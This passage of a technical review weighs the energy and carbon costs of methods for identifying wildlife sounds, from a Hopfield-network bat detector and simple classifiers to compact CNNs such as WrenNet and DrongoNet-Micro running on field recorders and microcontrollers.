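Saving energy in the field can still matter, because that energy often comes from batteries, whose manufacture causes emissions. Chen and colleagues use a figure of 0.107 kg of CO2 equivalent for one alkaline AA cell. A cell holds roughly 3 watt-hours, so this is about 36 kg per kWh, more than 250 times the figure for the British grid. A network that drains a recorder's batteries twice as fast therefore has a real carbon footprint, even though it uses little energy. Maistriaux, Pirson and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Carbon Footprint of Battery-Powered IoT Sensor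 Nodes for Environmental-Monitoring Applications*, found that a sensor's footprint also depends on how it travels to the site and how people replace it.

Disposal is the least certain part. Falk and colleagues warn that their figures are probably too low because the databases leave out illegal and informal dumping. Joanny (2019), a doctoral researcher who did fieldwork in Indonesia, argued that wildlife technology could become "downright counterproductive" if it leaked mercury, lead or lithium there. She mentioned efforts to replace lithium batteries and to swap second-hand monitoring equipment, but called them marginal. Her argument is a serious objection to placing electronics throughout forests, but a weaker one to neural networks, since a recorder becomes the same waste whether a CNN or a person analyses its recordings. The network adds to the waste only where using it requires extra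 hardware or leads people to replace equipment they already have.

### The cost of one use

A model's training happens once and its inference happens many times. If T is the training energy, N the number of uses and e the energy per inference, then:

cost per use = T ÷ N + e

As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and only e is left. A model that is dear to train but cheap to run can therefore overtake a rival with the opposite costs. Call the first model A and the rival B. They break even when:

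T_A ÷ N + e_A = T_B ÷ N + e_B

Multiplying both sides by N and rearranging gives:

N = (T_A − T_B) ÷ (e_B − e_A)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that A takes 100 kWh to train and 1 joule to process each three-second clip, while B takes 1 kWh to train and 5 joules per clip. Training A takes an extra 99 kWh, or 356 million joules. A saves 4 joules on each clip, so its total energy use falls below B's only after 89 million clips. The Gothenburg survey, at twenty clips a minute, comes to 12.8 million clips, so B would use less energy in total for that survey.

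| Clips analysed | A, joules per clip | B, joules per clip |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 29.1 | 5.3 |
| 89 million | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 billion | 1.4 | 5.0 |

For a single survey, B is the better choice by far. For a model that many surveys share, A is.

The break-even point depends on which energy use is counted. If A's makers used another 400 kWh on experiments, including it raises the break-even point to 449 million clips. A also has to reach that point before its makers replace it, because a new version starts with a new T. If the model that takes more energy to train also takes more energy to run, it never breaks even, and only better results could justify using it. The comparison assumes that the two models do the job equally well.

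### Who bears the training

A single project is unlikely to analyse 89 million clips, but BirdNET's users together may well do so. Applying the formula to one project therefore requires deciding how much of T to assign to it.

A ranger who downloads BirdNET today causes almost none of the energy use that went into training it. The training is already done, and the download only requires a server to send a 50-megabyte file. On the marginal view, we count only the energy, time and hardware that would not have been used without the project, which excludes past training. On the average view, each user bears a share of the training, because the makers trained the model for its users.

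The same question arises with old hardware. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) gives two estimates of the footprint of running a language model on discarded graphics cards. One treats the emissions from making the cards as already "spent", so reuse adds none. The other spreads them over the cards' second life. Life-cycle researchers make a related distinction between consequential assessment, which estimates what a decision changes, and attributional assessment, which estimates the burden that belongs to a product. Falk and colleagues chose attributional assessment because they wanted to describe the present impact of training rather than predict how the market would respond.

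If every user takes the marginal view, the users' totals add up to much less than the cost of the model. The average view counts the full cost, but someone has to choose what to divide it by. Dividing by project gives a school's weekend survey the same share as a national monitoring scheme. Dividing by clip is fairer, but nobody knows the total number of clips until people stop using the model. Kim and colleagues suggest dividing by the number of uses that the makers expect, which at least lets users calculate their share while the model is still in use. Otherwise, an early user's share would keep falling for years as people processed more clips.

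The marginal figure is the relevant one for a manager choosing a method this month, because refusing to download a model can't undo its training. But a funder deciding whether to pay for a new model should weigh all of its training against the uses it will probably serve, because that training hasn't happened yet.

### Whether use causes retraining

Gascoyne and Lomas's point about retraining is a reply to the manager. If wide use of a model leads its makers to retrain it, current users are partly responsible for that retraining.

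Even one small project can affect what Cornell or Google does. Suppose the makers train a new version of a model for every thousand projects that adopt the old one. Then 999 projects cause no training and one triggers an entire run. A project that doesn't know which it will be has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering the run, so in expectation it adds a thousandth of the energy, time and hardware use of that run. This equals its average share, but of the next model's training rather than the last one's.

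It is doubtful that retraining depends only on use, because makers also retrain when they have new recordings, a grant or a better design. BirdNET's list of labels more than doubled between versions 2.1 and 2.4, and some of that growth might have happened with half as many users. If only a tenth of retraining depends on use, each user's expected cost is a tenth of the average share. Evidence on this fraction is scarce. Retraining in response to demand is an indirect effect that works through people's behaviour, and Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, found that only 11% of the environmental studies they reviewed dealt with such effects. An agency that pays for or requests a new version also causes much more retraining than someone who downloads the app for a weekend.

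The argument also leaves out the savings that retraining can bring. BirdNET's computation per clip fell by 59% while its list of labels grew. If users cause retraining, they also cause such savings. A retraining that uses 2,500 kWh and saves 1 joule per clip recovers that energy after 9 billion clips, which may or may not be realistic, but anyone who attributes the training energy to users should also attribute the savings to them.

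### One project under both views

A hypothetical survey the size of Gothenburg's downloads a public classifier. The classifier's makers used 500 kWh for the final training run and 2,000 kWh for experiments. A thousand projects use the classifier before the next version is released, and together they analyse a billion clips. The survey itself uses 1 kWh for fine-tuning and 2 joules for each of its 12.8 million clips, a total of 8.1 kWh.

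| What the survey counts | Energy (kWh) | CO2 equivalent (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own computing only (marginal view) | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Also an equal share per project of all training | 10.6 | 1.4 |
| Also a tenth of its share per clip of an equally costly retraining | 11.3 | 1.5 |
| Also its share per clip of the final run | 14.5 | 1.9 |
| Also its share per clip of all training | 40.1 | 5.2 |

Each row adds its item to the survey's own 8.1 kWh, and emissions are again calculated at 0.13 kg per kWh. The highest total is five times the lowest, although the survey did the same work each time. Most of that gap depends on how many clips other projects analyse. If they analysed ten billion instead of one billion, the survey's share of the energy for all training would drop from 32 kWh to about 3 kWh.

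The table leaves out the hardware. One set of batteries for 30 recorders, at three AA cells each, comes to 9.6 kg by Chen and colleagues' figure, nearly twice the highest total for the computing.

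## The Hopfield network and other simple alternatives to deep learning

The most direct way for a survey to cut its computing is to run a simpler program. Gascoyne and Lomas's bat detector is an extreme case, because it needs only one recorded call per species. It is also a neural network, but of a simple type described in 1982 by John Hopfield, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

The detector distinguishes the common pipistrelle from the soprano pipistrelle, two small bats so alike that biologists did not treat them as separate species until the late 1990s. Their calls are far too high for humans to hear and differ mainly in peak frequency, the pitch at which a call carries the most energy. According to the field guides that Gascoyne and Lomas cite, a call that peaks below 48 kHz generally comes from a common pipistrelle, and one that peaks above 52 kHz generally comes from a soprano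 pipistrelle.

### Storing a pattern and recovering it

A CNN passes numbers forward from layer to layer. A Hopfield network has no layers. Every neuron connects to every other, and each has the value +1 or −1. A rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb sets the weight between neurons i and j to the product of their values in the pattern that the network should store:

wᵢⱼ = xᵢ × xⱼ

The weight between two neurons is +1 if they have the same value and −1 if they differ. No neuron connects to itself. Gascoyne and Lomas illustrate the rule with the seven-neuron pattern +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, +1.

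Suppose the network starts from a damaged copy in which the first and third values are wrong. To update a neuron, we multiply the value of each other neuron by its weight, add up the products, and keep only the sign of the sum. The first neuron's weights to the other six are +1, −1, +1, −1, −1 and +1, and their current values are +1, +1, +1, −1, −1 and +1. The sum is 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the first neuron changes to +1. The same calculation for the third neuron then gives −6, so it changes to −1. The network has now recovered the stored pattern, and further updates don't change it.

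| Step | Values of the seven neurons | E |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged copy | −1, +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1 | −1 |
| First neuron updated | +1, +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1 | −9 |
| Third neuron updated | +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, +1 | −21 |

The last column is a quantity that physicists call the network's energy, although it has nothing to do with joules or electricity:

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

(The full formula has another term for outside inputs, which are zero here.) An update never raises E, because a neuron changes only when its new value fits the weighted sum better than the old one. Seven neurons have only 128 possible states, so the network must eventually stop.

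The network doesn't always settle on the stored pattern. If five of the seven values are wrong at the start, it settles on the exact reverse of the pattern, which has the same E of −21. Networks that store several patterns can also settle on mixtures of them. Gascoyne and Lomas make use of these unintended results, known as spurious states, by labelling any sound that ends in one "unidentified".

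To store several patterns, we add up the weights for each pattern and divide by the number of neurons, N. Hopfield found that recall errors become severe beyond about 0.15N patterns, so seven neurons can hold only one. The bat detector needs little computation partly because it has few calls to recognise. Storing one call for each of the 343 candidate species in the Gothenburg survey would take about 2,300 neurons, with 2.6 million weights between them. That is almost as many as the 2.9 million parameters of MobileNet V2, and most birds have more than one call, so the network would need to be larger still.

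### From a bat call to a species

The program applies a Fourier transform to the whole sound file and picks out the peaks, the frequencies that carry the most energy. Each neuron represents a band of frequencies and takes the value +1 if its band contains a peak and −1 if it doesn't. Gascoyne and Lomas did this for one typical call of each species and stored the two patterns. For every other file, the program makes a pattern in the same way, updates the network until it stops changing, and compares the final state with the two stored patterns.

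The method never makes a spectrogram, so it doesn't record the order in which frequencies occur. A rising whistle and a falling one that cover the same range would produce the same peaks. That hardly matters for these two bats, but it would for many songbirds.

With only two stored calls, the network does something simpler still. If a and b are the two patterns, then:

wᵢⱼ = (aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ) ÷ N

With two stored patterns, the weight between a neuron on which they agree and one on which they differ is zero, because the two products cancel. The network therefore consists of two unconnected groups. Among the neurons on which the patterns differ, the network settles on the stored call that matches more of them at the start. Choosing the species therefore amounts to counting how many of the bands where only one stored call has a peak fit each species. The neurons on which the patterns agree affect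 only whether the network ends in a stored pattern or a reversed one. This is consistent with Gascoyne and Lomas's report that all their unidentified calls ended in reversed states. A few lines of code could do the same count without a network. With three or more stored sounds, the products no longer cancel so neatly, and the network does more than count.

### What the test found

The test files came from *Pipistrellus pipistrellus and Pipistrellus pygmaeus in the Iberian Peninsula* (Bertran, Alsina-Pagès and Tena, 2019). Tena had recorded the bats in the mountains near Madrid, and the team cut 662 recordings into silences and single calls, which averaged about 7 milliseconds. Gascoyne and Lomas used 9,980 of the calls and 404 of the silences. On a MacBook Air, their program stored the two sample calls in 3 milliseconds and processed all 10,384 files in 5.4 seconds, using 144 megabytes of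 memory.

A filter first removed files without a strong peak. These included all 404 silences, which Gascoyne and Lomas sensibly left out of the score because counting them would have inflated it. But 8,476 files remained, which means the filter had also removed 1,504 labelled calls. In a second test, they removed another 3,677 calls that peaked between 49 and 51 kHz, because the field guides advise against identifying such calls.

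| Calls in the score | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled calls, with filtered ones counted as missed | 9,980 | 61% |
| Calls that passed the filter | 8,476 | 72% |
| The same, without peaks between 49 and 51 kHz | 4,799 | 80% |

The first row is calculated from their figures. Removing the ambiguous calls is defensible, since a careful bat surveyor wouldn't name them either, and the network seems to have been right about only about 61% of them. But the 80% applies to fewer than half of the labelled calls.

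Gascoyne and Lomas compare their result with an accuracy of 74% for a CNN that the data set's makers had trained. That figure is actually an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a program's detections that are right) with recall (the share of real calls that it finds). It comes from a harder test, which included silence as a third category alongside the two bats and kept the ambiguous calls. When Bertran and colleagues gave the CNN slices of 50 milliseconds instead of 20, its F1 scores rose to 81% and 83% for the two bats. The Hopfield network's F1 scores were 72% and 74% before the ambiguous calls were removed, and 81% for both species afterwards.

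The CNN's scores may be too high, however. Bertran and colleagues set aside a fifth of the data for testing but do not report keeping all the calls from one recording together, and a network can score well on a call if it was trained on others that the same bat made a moment earlier. In one analysis in *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026), accuracy was 70% when a random split put pieces of the same calls into both the training and test sets, and 41% when each recording was kept entirely in one set. On this evidence, neither network is clearly more accurate, but the CNN needed thousands of labelled calls and the Hopfield network needed two.

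### What took six and a half minutes

Gascoyne and Lomas measured time and memory but not energy, and they did not run a CNN. They compared their 3 milliseconds of training with ResNet-50's 14 days on an old graphics card. A more natural comparison is with the data set's own CNN, which has two convolutional layers of eight filters each and needs roughly a million operations per call. At five billion operations a second, a laptop would take about six minutes to make fifty passes through 11,000 training examples, with three million operations per example. That is still over 100,000 times as long as 3 milliseconds, but six minutes of training would not stop anyone from using the CNN.

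Their other comparison concerns spectrograms. Converting the 10,384 files into spectrogram images took the same laptop 6.5 minutes, 72 times as long as the Hopfield program's whole run, and they conclude that this step makes CNNs costly. It is possible to check this by counting. A Fourier transform of n samples takes about 5n × log₂n operations. The files hold less than four minutes of sound, even if every silence lasts the maximum of 400 milliseconds, and at 384,000 samples a second that is about 89 million samples. A common way to make a spectrogram is to transform 512 samples at a time and move on by 256:

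89 million ÷ 256 ≈ 349,000 transforms

349,000 × 5 × 512 × 9 ≈ 8 billion operations

BirdNET performs that many operations to analyse ten clips, or half a minute of sound. At five billion operations a second, the laptop would finish them in less than two seconds.

The Hopfield program also needs Fourier transforms, one long one for each file instead of many short ones. The same formula gives about 7 billion operations for these, and the program finished them and everything else in 5.4 seconds. The transforms can't account for the 6.5 minutes, so nearly all of that time must have gone on something else, most likely drawing and saving the pictures. Gascoyne and Lomas mention that the pictures took up more than twice as much storage as the sound files, so they were saved to disk. A CNN doesn't need the pictures, because it can take the grid of numbers straight from memory, as BirdNET does.

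Even the slow method uses little energy. If the laptop drew 20 watts, it would use 2.2 watt-hours in 6.5 minutes, or about a third of a gram of CO2 equivalent at the recent British figure.

The memory figure of 144 megabytes needs a similar correction, but this one favours the detector. A Hopfield network with 14 neurons has 91 separate weights, which would fit in a few hundred bytes, so almost all of the memory must be taken up by the programming language, its libraries and the sound files. The current program is far too large for the small chips in field recorders, but a version written for such a chip could be tiny.

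### A threshold at 50 kHz

For two species that differ mainly in pitch, the simplest alternative to a CNN is a frequency threshold that labels calls peaking below 50 kHz as common pipistrelle and those peaking above it as soprano. Gascoyne and Lomas did not test this rule, but its accuracy can be estimated almost directly from their results. They report finding no case in which the network disagreed with manual identification from field guides, which relies on peak frequency. If so, the threshold would give the same answer as the network for every call the network identified. Of the 4,799 calls in the final test, the network got about 3,857 right and left 104 unidentified. The threshold would get the same 3,857 right and some of the 104, for an accuracy between 80% and 83%.

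This is an inference, and the paper elsewhere claims agreement only for "the vast majority" of the calls examined. But removing calls between 49 and 51 kHz already required the peak frequency of each call, which is all a threshold needs. Like the network, a rule could also label some calls "unidentified", such as any between 48 and 52 kHz.

Others have long relied on this property of bat calls. USGS, the American government's geological survey, notes that when storage was scarce many bat workers kept only the dominant frequency in each slice of time, and that models trained on such data have "performed reasonably well". The Goertzel algorithm finds the energy at a few chosen pitches, using about three operations per sample for each pitch. Checking two pitches takes about six operations per sample, compared with nearly sixty for a full transform of a typical pipistrelle call. In a student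 project at the University of Edinburgh, Oswin (2024) used the algorithm to reduce the time a bat detector spent on spectrograms.

So the bat study is weak evidence for Hopfield networks in particular, because it doesn't show that the network adds anything to the frequencies fed into it. It is better evidence that some monitoring tasks are easy enough to need hardly any computing.

### Were the labels wrong?

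Gascoyne and Lomas argue that the true accuracy is much higher than 80%, because most of the apparent errors were errors in the labels. To label the recordings, software first named the species in each one, and Tena then checked every file by hand, measuring at least two calls per sequence. The team later split the recordings into single calls, so if two bats of different species flew past together, some of the calls could easily have got the wrong label. Gascoyne and Lomas looked at original recordings from before the split and write that these confirmed their suspicion.

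Their main test is circular, because the network and the field guides both sort calls by frequency and would agree even where both were wrong. Tena had more information, including the shape and length of the calls and the intervals between them. Bertran and colleagues also point out that bats change their calls in response to habitat and other bats, so a common pipistrelle might well produce an occasional call at 52 kHz. A label that contradicts one call's frequency may be a mistake, or it may be correct because of information that the call doesn't contain.

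Looking at the original recordings is a better test, but Gascoyne and Lomas do not say how many they examined. About 940 labels in the final test, or one in five, would have to be wrong to explain every error. Experts who had not seen the network's answers could settle the matter by relabelling a random sample of calls in their original sequences.

### One example per species

The detector's best feature may be how little data it needs. It could start work as soon as someone recorded the first clear call of a rare animal. Gascoyne and Lomas also value its transparency. A user can follow the network from one update to the next and see which frequencies led to which name, while a fieldworker can learn very little from the weights of a CNN. They say this transparency revealed the problems in the data set, although a simple chart of peak frequencies would also have exposed the ambiguous calls.

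The accuracy then depends on the chosen example. Gascoyne and Lomas picked calls that were typical of each species, and they don't report how the accuracy would change with a different pair. One example can't be enough for animals with varied songs. In a contest described below, other researchers used a collection of songs from just ten male yellowhammers, which contained 21 song types.

Methods that need only one example also existed before this study. Clink and Ahmad (2025), in *gibbonNetR*, list spectrogram cross-correlation among the early methods for finding calls in long recordings. This method slides a spectrogram of one call, the template, along the recording's spectrogram and computes how well the two match at each position. This takes more arithmetic than comparing a few peaks, but it preserves the order of the notes. Users would learn more from comparing the Hopfield network with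 template matching than with ResNet-50.

*AI, bat recognition and beyond*, a poster by Lomas and Gascoyne (2024), reported that an early version of the Wolverhampton group's method also recognised the two bats in raw recordings from two kinds of field recorder. In the later zoo study, Lomas and colleagues tested the method on another animal in a noisier setting, an enclosure with three black-and-white ruffed lemurs. They stored an alarm call, which peaks at 0.93 kHz, and a low "grumble", which peaks at 0.32 kHz, in a network of 14 neurons. The network labelled one second of sound at a time, and two consecutive seconds labelled as a grumble counted as a grumble.

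The first attempt had an overall accuracy of 83%. A program that labelled every event "no call" would have scored 84%, because 1,263 of the 1,498 events in the test were not calls. Only 53% of the reported grumbles were real, and many of the false ones were the sound of lemurs moving along the branch that held the recorder. Lomas and colleagues then stored a sample of that noise as a third sound and increased the network to 34 neurons. The share of reported grumbles that were real rose to 80%, the share of alarms that the network found rose from 69% to 84%, and overall accuracy rose to 94%.

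This is a more convincing use of the method than the bats. Three sounds overlap, so a single threshold could not have done it as easily. A keeper could also add another noise in seconds, and the program processed 5.5 hours of sound a minute on a laptop. But the recordings came from one microphone and three animals, and the paper doesn't say whether the settings were chosen and tested on separate recordings. As with the bats, there was no comparison with a CNN, although the paper cites one that Batist and colleagues had built for the same species in Madagascar. Independent tests of the Hopfield detector would help, since the published tests seem to come only from the group that invented it.

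### Simple methods tested beside CNNs

Other researchers have tested simple methods and CNNs on the same recordings. Tao, Quere and colleagues (2025) report the result most favourable to simple methods in *Computationally-efficient Call Classification of New Zealand Birds using Texture-based Features*. They sorted eight-second clips into six categories: male and female calls of two kiwi species, the boom of the Australasian bittern, and background noise.

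Their best method describes the texture of the sound wave. The program compares each sample in the recording with the four before it and the four after it, writing 1 for each neighbour that is larger and 0 for each that isn't. The eight digits form a binary number between 0 and 255. Statistics on how often each number occurs in the clip go to a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary that best separates the categories. The CNN was EfficientNetV2S, which had learned from photographs before the team trained it on bird calls.

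The SVM had the highest F1 score in four of the six categories. Scores for the better texture methods were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for the CNN. Processing 172 clips took the SVM 0.022 seconds and the CNN 1.764 seconds, 80 times as long. The paper doesn't make clear whether these times include computing the textures. They may not, because the fastest texture method took 13 milliseconds and would have had to make 88 million comparisons between samples in that time. The team did not measure energy.

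The CNN may have had too little training data for a fair comparison. The collection held about 88,000 clips, but the researchers divided it into 20 rounds of testing with equal numbers from each category. If the 172 clips were the fifth of each round that they reserved for testing, the CNN had only about 520 clips to train on in each round, or fewer than 90 per category, which is very few for a network with some 20 million parameters. The result is still useful to anyone who has only a few hundred labelled clips, but it is weaker evidence of what a CNN could do with all 88,000.

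A shortage of examples doesn't always favour the simpler method. *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* also reports a test with 24 kinds of call and only 34 to 100 examples of each. One of the methods was a random forest, in which many decision trees each classify a call using a series of yes-or-no questions about measurements of the sound, and the most common answer is chosen. Calls from the same recording never appeared in both training and test sets.

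| Method | Average F1 score over 24 kinds of call |
|---|---|
| Random forest on summary measurements of the spectrum | 0.56 |
| EfficientNet-B0, a small CNN | 0.74 |
| MobileNetV2, a small CNN | 0.74 |
| BirdNET's internal features with a simple classifier | 0.75 |

The random forest was clearly worse here. With 24 kinds of call to separate, a few summary measurements may discard too much information, while a CNN can learn which details matter. The method in the last row gets much of its accuracy from BirdNET's earlier training and needed no training on a graphics card, so a project with few examples and a cheap computer may not have to settle for a random forest.

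### Detectors designed by hand

When a project needs to detect only one species, an expert can often name a feature that identifies it. *Bioacoustics on Tiny Hardware at the BioDCASE 2025 Challenge* (Carmantini, Benhamadi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a contest that tested this idea against small CNNs on identical hardware. Each entrant built a detector for the yellowhammer, a declining farmland bird, from two hours of recordings, and the detector had to run on a cheap microcontroller. The organisers then scored every entry on songs from two birds that no entrant had heard.

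*Targeted Feature Extraction for Bird Sound Classification Systems* (Oguamanam, Machowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest entry. The entry measures how much the spectrum changes from moment to moment between 5 and 8 kHz, where the yellowhammer's song is strongest, and computes the mean and variance of that change over the clip. A linear SVM then draws a straight line between yellowhammers and everything else. The same team also entered a small CNN, and the table compares both with the organisers' CNN and the best of the other entries. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks yellowhammer songs above other sounds, and 100% is perfect.

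| Detector | Average precision | Time per clip (ms) | Peak memory (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two measurements and an SVM | 96.5% | 17 | 780 |
| The same team's CNN | 97.3% | 42 | 18,364 |
| Best other entry, a CNN | 98.6% | 89 | 20,924 |
| Organisers' CNN | 99.7% | 495 | 58,360 |

The SVM took a thirtieth as long as the organisers' CNN, and two other CNNs in the contest scored below 75%. The SVM spent almost all of its time preparing the sound and only 0.2 milliseconds classifying it. For the same team's CNN, preparation took 34 of the 42 milliseconds. Gascoyne and Lomas are therefore right that preparing sound can take longer than classifying it, at least when the classifier is small. But dropping the CNN doesn't avoid this preparation, because the SVM's two measurements also come from a series of short Fourier transforms.

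Two models whose average precision differs by only one or two points can perform very differently in the field. Oguamanam and colleagues report that, in their own tests, the SVM missed 8% of yellowhammers and raised a false alarm on 21.5% of other clips, while their CNN missed 20% but raised a false alarm on only 0.5%. If 100 out of 10,000 clips contained a yellowhammer, the SVM would find 92 of them and raise about 2,130 false alarms, so only 4% of its detections would be real. The CNN would find 80 and raise about 50 false alarms. The SVM's error rates are uncertain, because they don't match either of the two accuracy figures that the team gives for it. A stricter setting would reduce its false alarms, but it would also miss more birds. Still, a recorder that saves or transmits every detection could lose much of the benefit of the lighter program, and someone would still have to listen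 to the detections.

In *Deep Learning in the Wild*, Rahman and O'Donnell (2026) present a trial from La Amistad, a remote area without mains power or phone coverage. Their company had run BirdNET on small solar-powered computers there to detect the three-wattled bellbird and the chestnut-mandibled toucan, and wanted longer battery life and fewer false alarms. They wrote a filter for harmonic sounds. The example in their slides has a base note at about 1,370 Hz and overtones at roughly regular intervals above it. They then trained a random forest and a small neural network without convolutions on 20 measurements of the sound.

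| Method | F1, bellbird | F1, toucan | Size | Estimated battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BirdNET | 0.81 | 0.99 | 25 MB | 2.5 days |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.93 | 6 MB | 4.2 days |
| Small neural network | 0.88 | 0.95 | under 0.1 MB | not yet known |

The simpler methods did better on the bellbird and worse on the toucan, but the slides don't give the number of test clips, so the differences may not mean much. The gain in battery life is large enough that someone can visit the site less often. It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from the random forest, because the company also replaced the Raspberry Pi, which used more power than any other part, with a simpler board. BirdNET needed the Raspberry Pi, so a lighter program may save energy mostly by making it possible to use a smaller computer.

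## Small convolutional networks on field recorders and cameras

The Hopfield network that Lomas and colleagues used for lemur calls has 34 neurons and 561 separate weights, and a convolutional network can be of similar size. *Ultra-Compact CNN Architectures for Tropical Bird Audio Detection on Microcontrollers* (Zabidi, Idris and Idris, 2026) describes DrongoNet-Micro, a convolutional network for recorders in tropical forests. It has 919 parameters, and its file is about 6 kilobytes, roughly an eight-thousandth the size of BirdNET's. It decides whether a three-second clip contains a bird of any kind, so that the recorder can save only the clips with birds. In a test on 5,000 clips, half of them with birds, it found 98.3% of the clips with birds and raised a false alarm on 18% of the others. Without further training, BirdNET found at most 82% of the clips with birds in the same collection,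 although it can also name the species.

A network this small works only on the kind of sound it was trained on. When Zabidi and colleagues trained DrongoNet-Micro on two collections of recordings and tested it on a third, its AUC was 0.52. AUC is the chance that a network gives a random clip with a bird a higher score than a random clip without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A CNN with 373,000 parameters scored at least 0.73 in the same test. Anyone who wants to use DrongoNet in the Amazon would have to label local clips and retrain it, although the training takes only about ten minutes on an old gaming graphics card.

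### How to shrink a network

The simplest way is to use fewer filters. Each filter produces a grid of results, called a channel, and every filter in the next layer needs a separate set of weights for each channel. Halving the number of filters throughout therefore cuts both the weights and the multiplications to roughly a quarter. A single layer may also contain most of a small network's weights. Zabidi and colleagues started from an earlier CNN for corn buntings. About 25,300 of its 25,600 parameters connect the last channels to eight units. They replaced these connections with one average per channel.

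Separable convolutions split a layer's work into two steps. An ordinary layer with 32 input channels and 32 filters of three by three needs this many weights:

3 × 3 × 32 × 32 = 9,216

A separable layer first slides one small filter over each channel, and then mixes the 32 results at every position:

(3 × 3 × 32) + (32 × 32) = 1,312

That is a seventh of the weights, and the number of multiplications also falls to a seventh. The MobileNet family of CNNs uses this design.

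Quantisation stores a network's numbers less precisely. Each weight normally takes 32 bits, while an 8-bit integer can take only 256 values. If the weights run from −1 to 1, rounding moves each by at most about 0.004. The file shrinks to a quarter of its size, and small chips handle integers much faster than decimal numbers. Quantisation barely changed DrongoNet's AUC, but it raised one bird detector's error on the test clips sevenfold, so *PolyChirp* (Duboisset, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) had to exclude that detector from its comparison.

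*Future of Edge AI in biodiversity monitoring* (Vuilliomenet, Jones and Wilson, 2026), a review of 82 studies, describes two further methods. Pruning removes weights that hardly affect the output, although this saves time only if the software can skip the removed weights. Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate the scores of a larger "teacher". If the teacher gives a clip 0.7 for song thrush and 0.2 for mistle thrush, the student can learn that the two sound alike, which it could not learn from the label "song thrush" alone.

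These methods don't always help. Separable convolutions reduced the AUC of an early DrongoNet from 0.982 to 0.956 and made the file larger, because they save little in a network with so few filters. Distillation also made DrongoNet-Micro slightly worse. Zabidi and colleagues suspect that the teacher, which used spectrograms with 80 frequency bands, was passing on details that the student could not detect with only 16 bands.

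A better design can save more than compression does. MegaDetector is a widely used program that finds animals in camera-trap photographs. According to Vuilliomenet and colleagues, its fifth version has 121 million parameters and its compact sixth version has 22 million. The smaller network finds 85% of the animals, compared with 73% for the larger one, but 92% of its detections are correct, compared with 96%.

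### Naming birds on an AudioMoth

BirdNET is far too big to run on an AudioMoth. *Enabling Multi-Species Bird Classification on Low-Power Bioacoustic Loggers* (Ciapponi, Mannini and colleagues, 2025) presents WrenNet, a CNN that can identify birds on such a device. WrenNet uses separable convolutions and 8-bit numbers, and was trained partly on BirdNET's scores. The team measured it on an AudioMoth development board and a Raspberry Pi 3B+, and ran an 8-bit version of BirdNET on the same Pi.

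| Network and device | Seconds per 3-second clip | Power (watts) | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WrenNet on AudioMoth | 1.69 | 0.046 | 0.077 |
| WrenNet on Raspberry Pi | 0.061 | 2.80 | 0.172 |
| BirdNET on Raspberry Pi | 0.978 | 2.84 | 2.79 |

The Pi draws almost the same power running either network, so WrenNet, which finishes in a sixteenth of the time, uses a sixteenth of the other network's energy. The AudioMoth takes 28 times as long as the Pi to run WrenNet, but it draws a sixtieth of the power and so uses less than half the energy.

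BirdNET has 6,522 labels, while WrenNet chooses among 70 species from the Alps and is right 70.1% of the time. Ciapponi and colleagues don't give BirdNET's accuracy for all 70, but they compare it with versions of WrenNet trained separately for smaller groups. On eight species with distinctive calls, WrenNet scored 90% and BirdNET 91%. On 13 easily confused species, such as thrushes and tits, WrenNet scored 74% and BirdNET 83%. A project that follows a few distinctive birds would lose very little accuracy by using WrenNet, but a survey of the whole community would lose more. All the clips used came from Xeno-canto, a website where people share bird recordings. Many of those recordings are clearer than what a recorder on a tree picks up, so both networks may do worse in the field.

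The sixteenfold saving also applies only to the calculation. BirdNET keeps the Pi busy about a third of the time, and the Pi still uses power while it waits for the next clip. If it draws 2 watts when idle, its average power is 2.27 watts with BirdNET and 2.02 watts with WrenNet, a saving of only 11%. To save much more, a project would have to put the computer to sleep between clips or replace it with a smaller one, as Rahman and O'Donnell's company did at La Amistad.

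### Faster chips and the cost of the spectrogram

Duboisset and colleagues measured how energy use relates to running time on one low-power chip made by Nordic. They ran each network with up to three different pieces of software, and the chip drew about 4.9 milliwatts whichever they used. One small CNN took 113, 245 or 536 milliseconds, depending on the software, and used 0.49, 1.12 or 2.56 millijoules (thousandths of a joule). On this chip, measuring running time is therefore almost as good as measuring energy. This doesn't hold between chips, since a Raspberry Pi Pico 2 ran the same tasks in about half to three-quarters of the time but used 6.5 to 12 times as much energy.

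The Nordic chip also has a neural accelerator, a separate circuit that does only the kinds of arithmetic that such networks need most. It draws twice the power of the main processor but finishes so much sooner that it uses far less energy. For one of the team's larger networks, the difference was nearly a hundredfold:

| Where the network runs | Time for the network | Energy for the network (mJ) | Energy for the spectrogram (mJ) | Total (mJ) |
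|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main processor | 3.1 s | 16 | 0.59 | 16.6 |
| Neural accelerator | 0.018 s | 0.165 | 0.515 | 0.68 |

The main processor needs more than three seconds for each three-second clip, so it can't keep up with continuous sound. The accelerator can, and it also uses less energy. The Jetson's faster power mode, by contrast, gained speed only by drawing more power. Total energy use falls by a factor of 24 rather than 100 because the chip still has to make the spectrogram, which now takes three-quarters of the energy.

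Skipping the spectrogram increased energy use. Duboisset and colleagues also tested a CNN with only 748 parameters that takes in the 48,000 raw samples of each clip, and it used 11.9 millijoules. The CNN that took 113 milliseconds has 34 times as many parameters but used only 2.7 millijoules, even with an older and more demanding kind of spectrogram. A spectrogram condenses the sound before the network processes it, so the filters have fewer positions to cover.

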